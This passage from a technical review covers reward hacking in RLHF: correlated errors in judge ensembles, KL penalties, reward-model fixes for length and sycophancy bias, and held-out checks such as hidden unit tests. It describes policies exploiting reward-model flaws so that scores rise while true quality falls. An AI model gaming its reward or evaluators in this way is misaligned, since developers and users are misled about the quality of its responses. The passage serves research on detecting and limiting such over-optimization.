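Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If *J* judges each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

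$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths, and adding more judges can't bring it below half. The remaining error matters more when there are more candidates to choose from. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how much the selected response can be overrated. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it doubles when the number goes from 4 to 256.

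Scores alone provably can't reveal an error shared by every judge in an ensemble. If every judge overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if those responses were better. Agreement among the judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Ensembles need no new labels, whether the existing ones are human or automatic. A developer could also combine scorers trained on different kinds of labels, which should share fewer errors.

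### Limiting drift and changing the reward model

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is meant to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that it worked no better than stopping training early. For a given amount of drift from the initial policy, the penalty raised the reward-model score but did not measurably improve true quality. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

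Applying a penalty requires no labels, but the developer has to decide how strong to make it. The reward model's score can't guide that choice, because it keeps rising past the best stopping point. The developer instead needs tests or answer keys for checkable tasks, and usually human judgments for other tasks.

Other remedies change how the reward model learns. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoliReward* that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't limit the score gaps between good responses, so a reward model can give a few of them extreme scores for irrelevant features. For video models, they add pairs in which both videos are good and train the reward model to score them equally. Their annotators label each video as pass or fail. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these labels, compared with 55% when choosing between two videos, and agreement was still higher after correcting for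 chance.

A reward model corrected only for length can still fail under optimization. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN, a reward model that separates length from quality, on unfamiliar prompts. True quality rose slightly under best-of-N but fell during PPO. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, had the opposite result. Their own method, which trains one network on both preference comparisons and ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, did better than the others in both settings. It requires ratings in addition to comparisons, though fewer of them.

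Yang and colleagues try to remove biases without naming them in advance. They split the reward model's internal representation into two parts, calculate the score from one, and train the other to contain nothing that predicts preferences. The resulting reward models were less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But when annotators prefer longer responses, length predicts the labels and could end up in the part that determines the score, so it isn't obvious why the method should work in that case.

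### Using a separate judge for evaluation

In the PairRM results, only the outside benchmarks showed the decline, so a rising score isn't enough evidence of progress. A separate judge doesn't prevent over-optimization, but the developer can use it to decide when to stop and which policy to keep.

Automatic labels make outside checks easy for some tasks. A developer can keep some unit tests hidden from the policy, or score its answers to new problems with an answer key. For a scorer trained on text overlap, the check must measure something other than overlap. Afrin and Shihab recommend outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the ensemble, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

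A language model can do routine evaluation of responses to open-ended requests, such as those for advice or creative writing, but people have to check whether its judgments match theirs. A second model trained on the same human labels is a weaker check. Meta's pointwise and pairwise judges were both trained on the same annotators' comparisons, so both could reward a habit that those annotators liked but Meta's users didn't.
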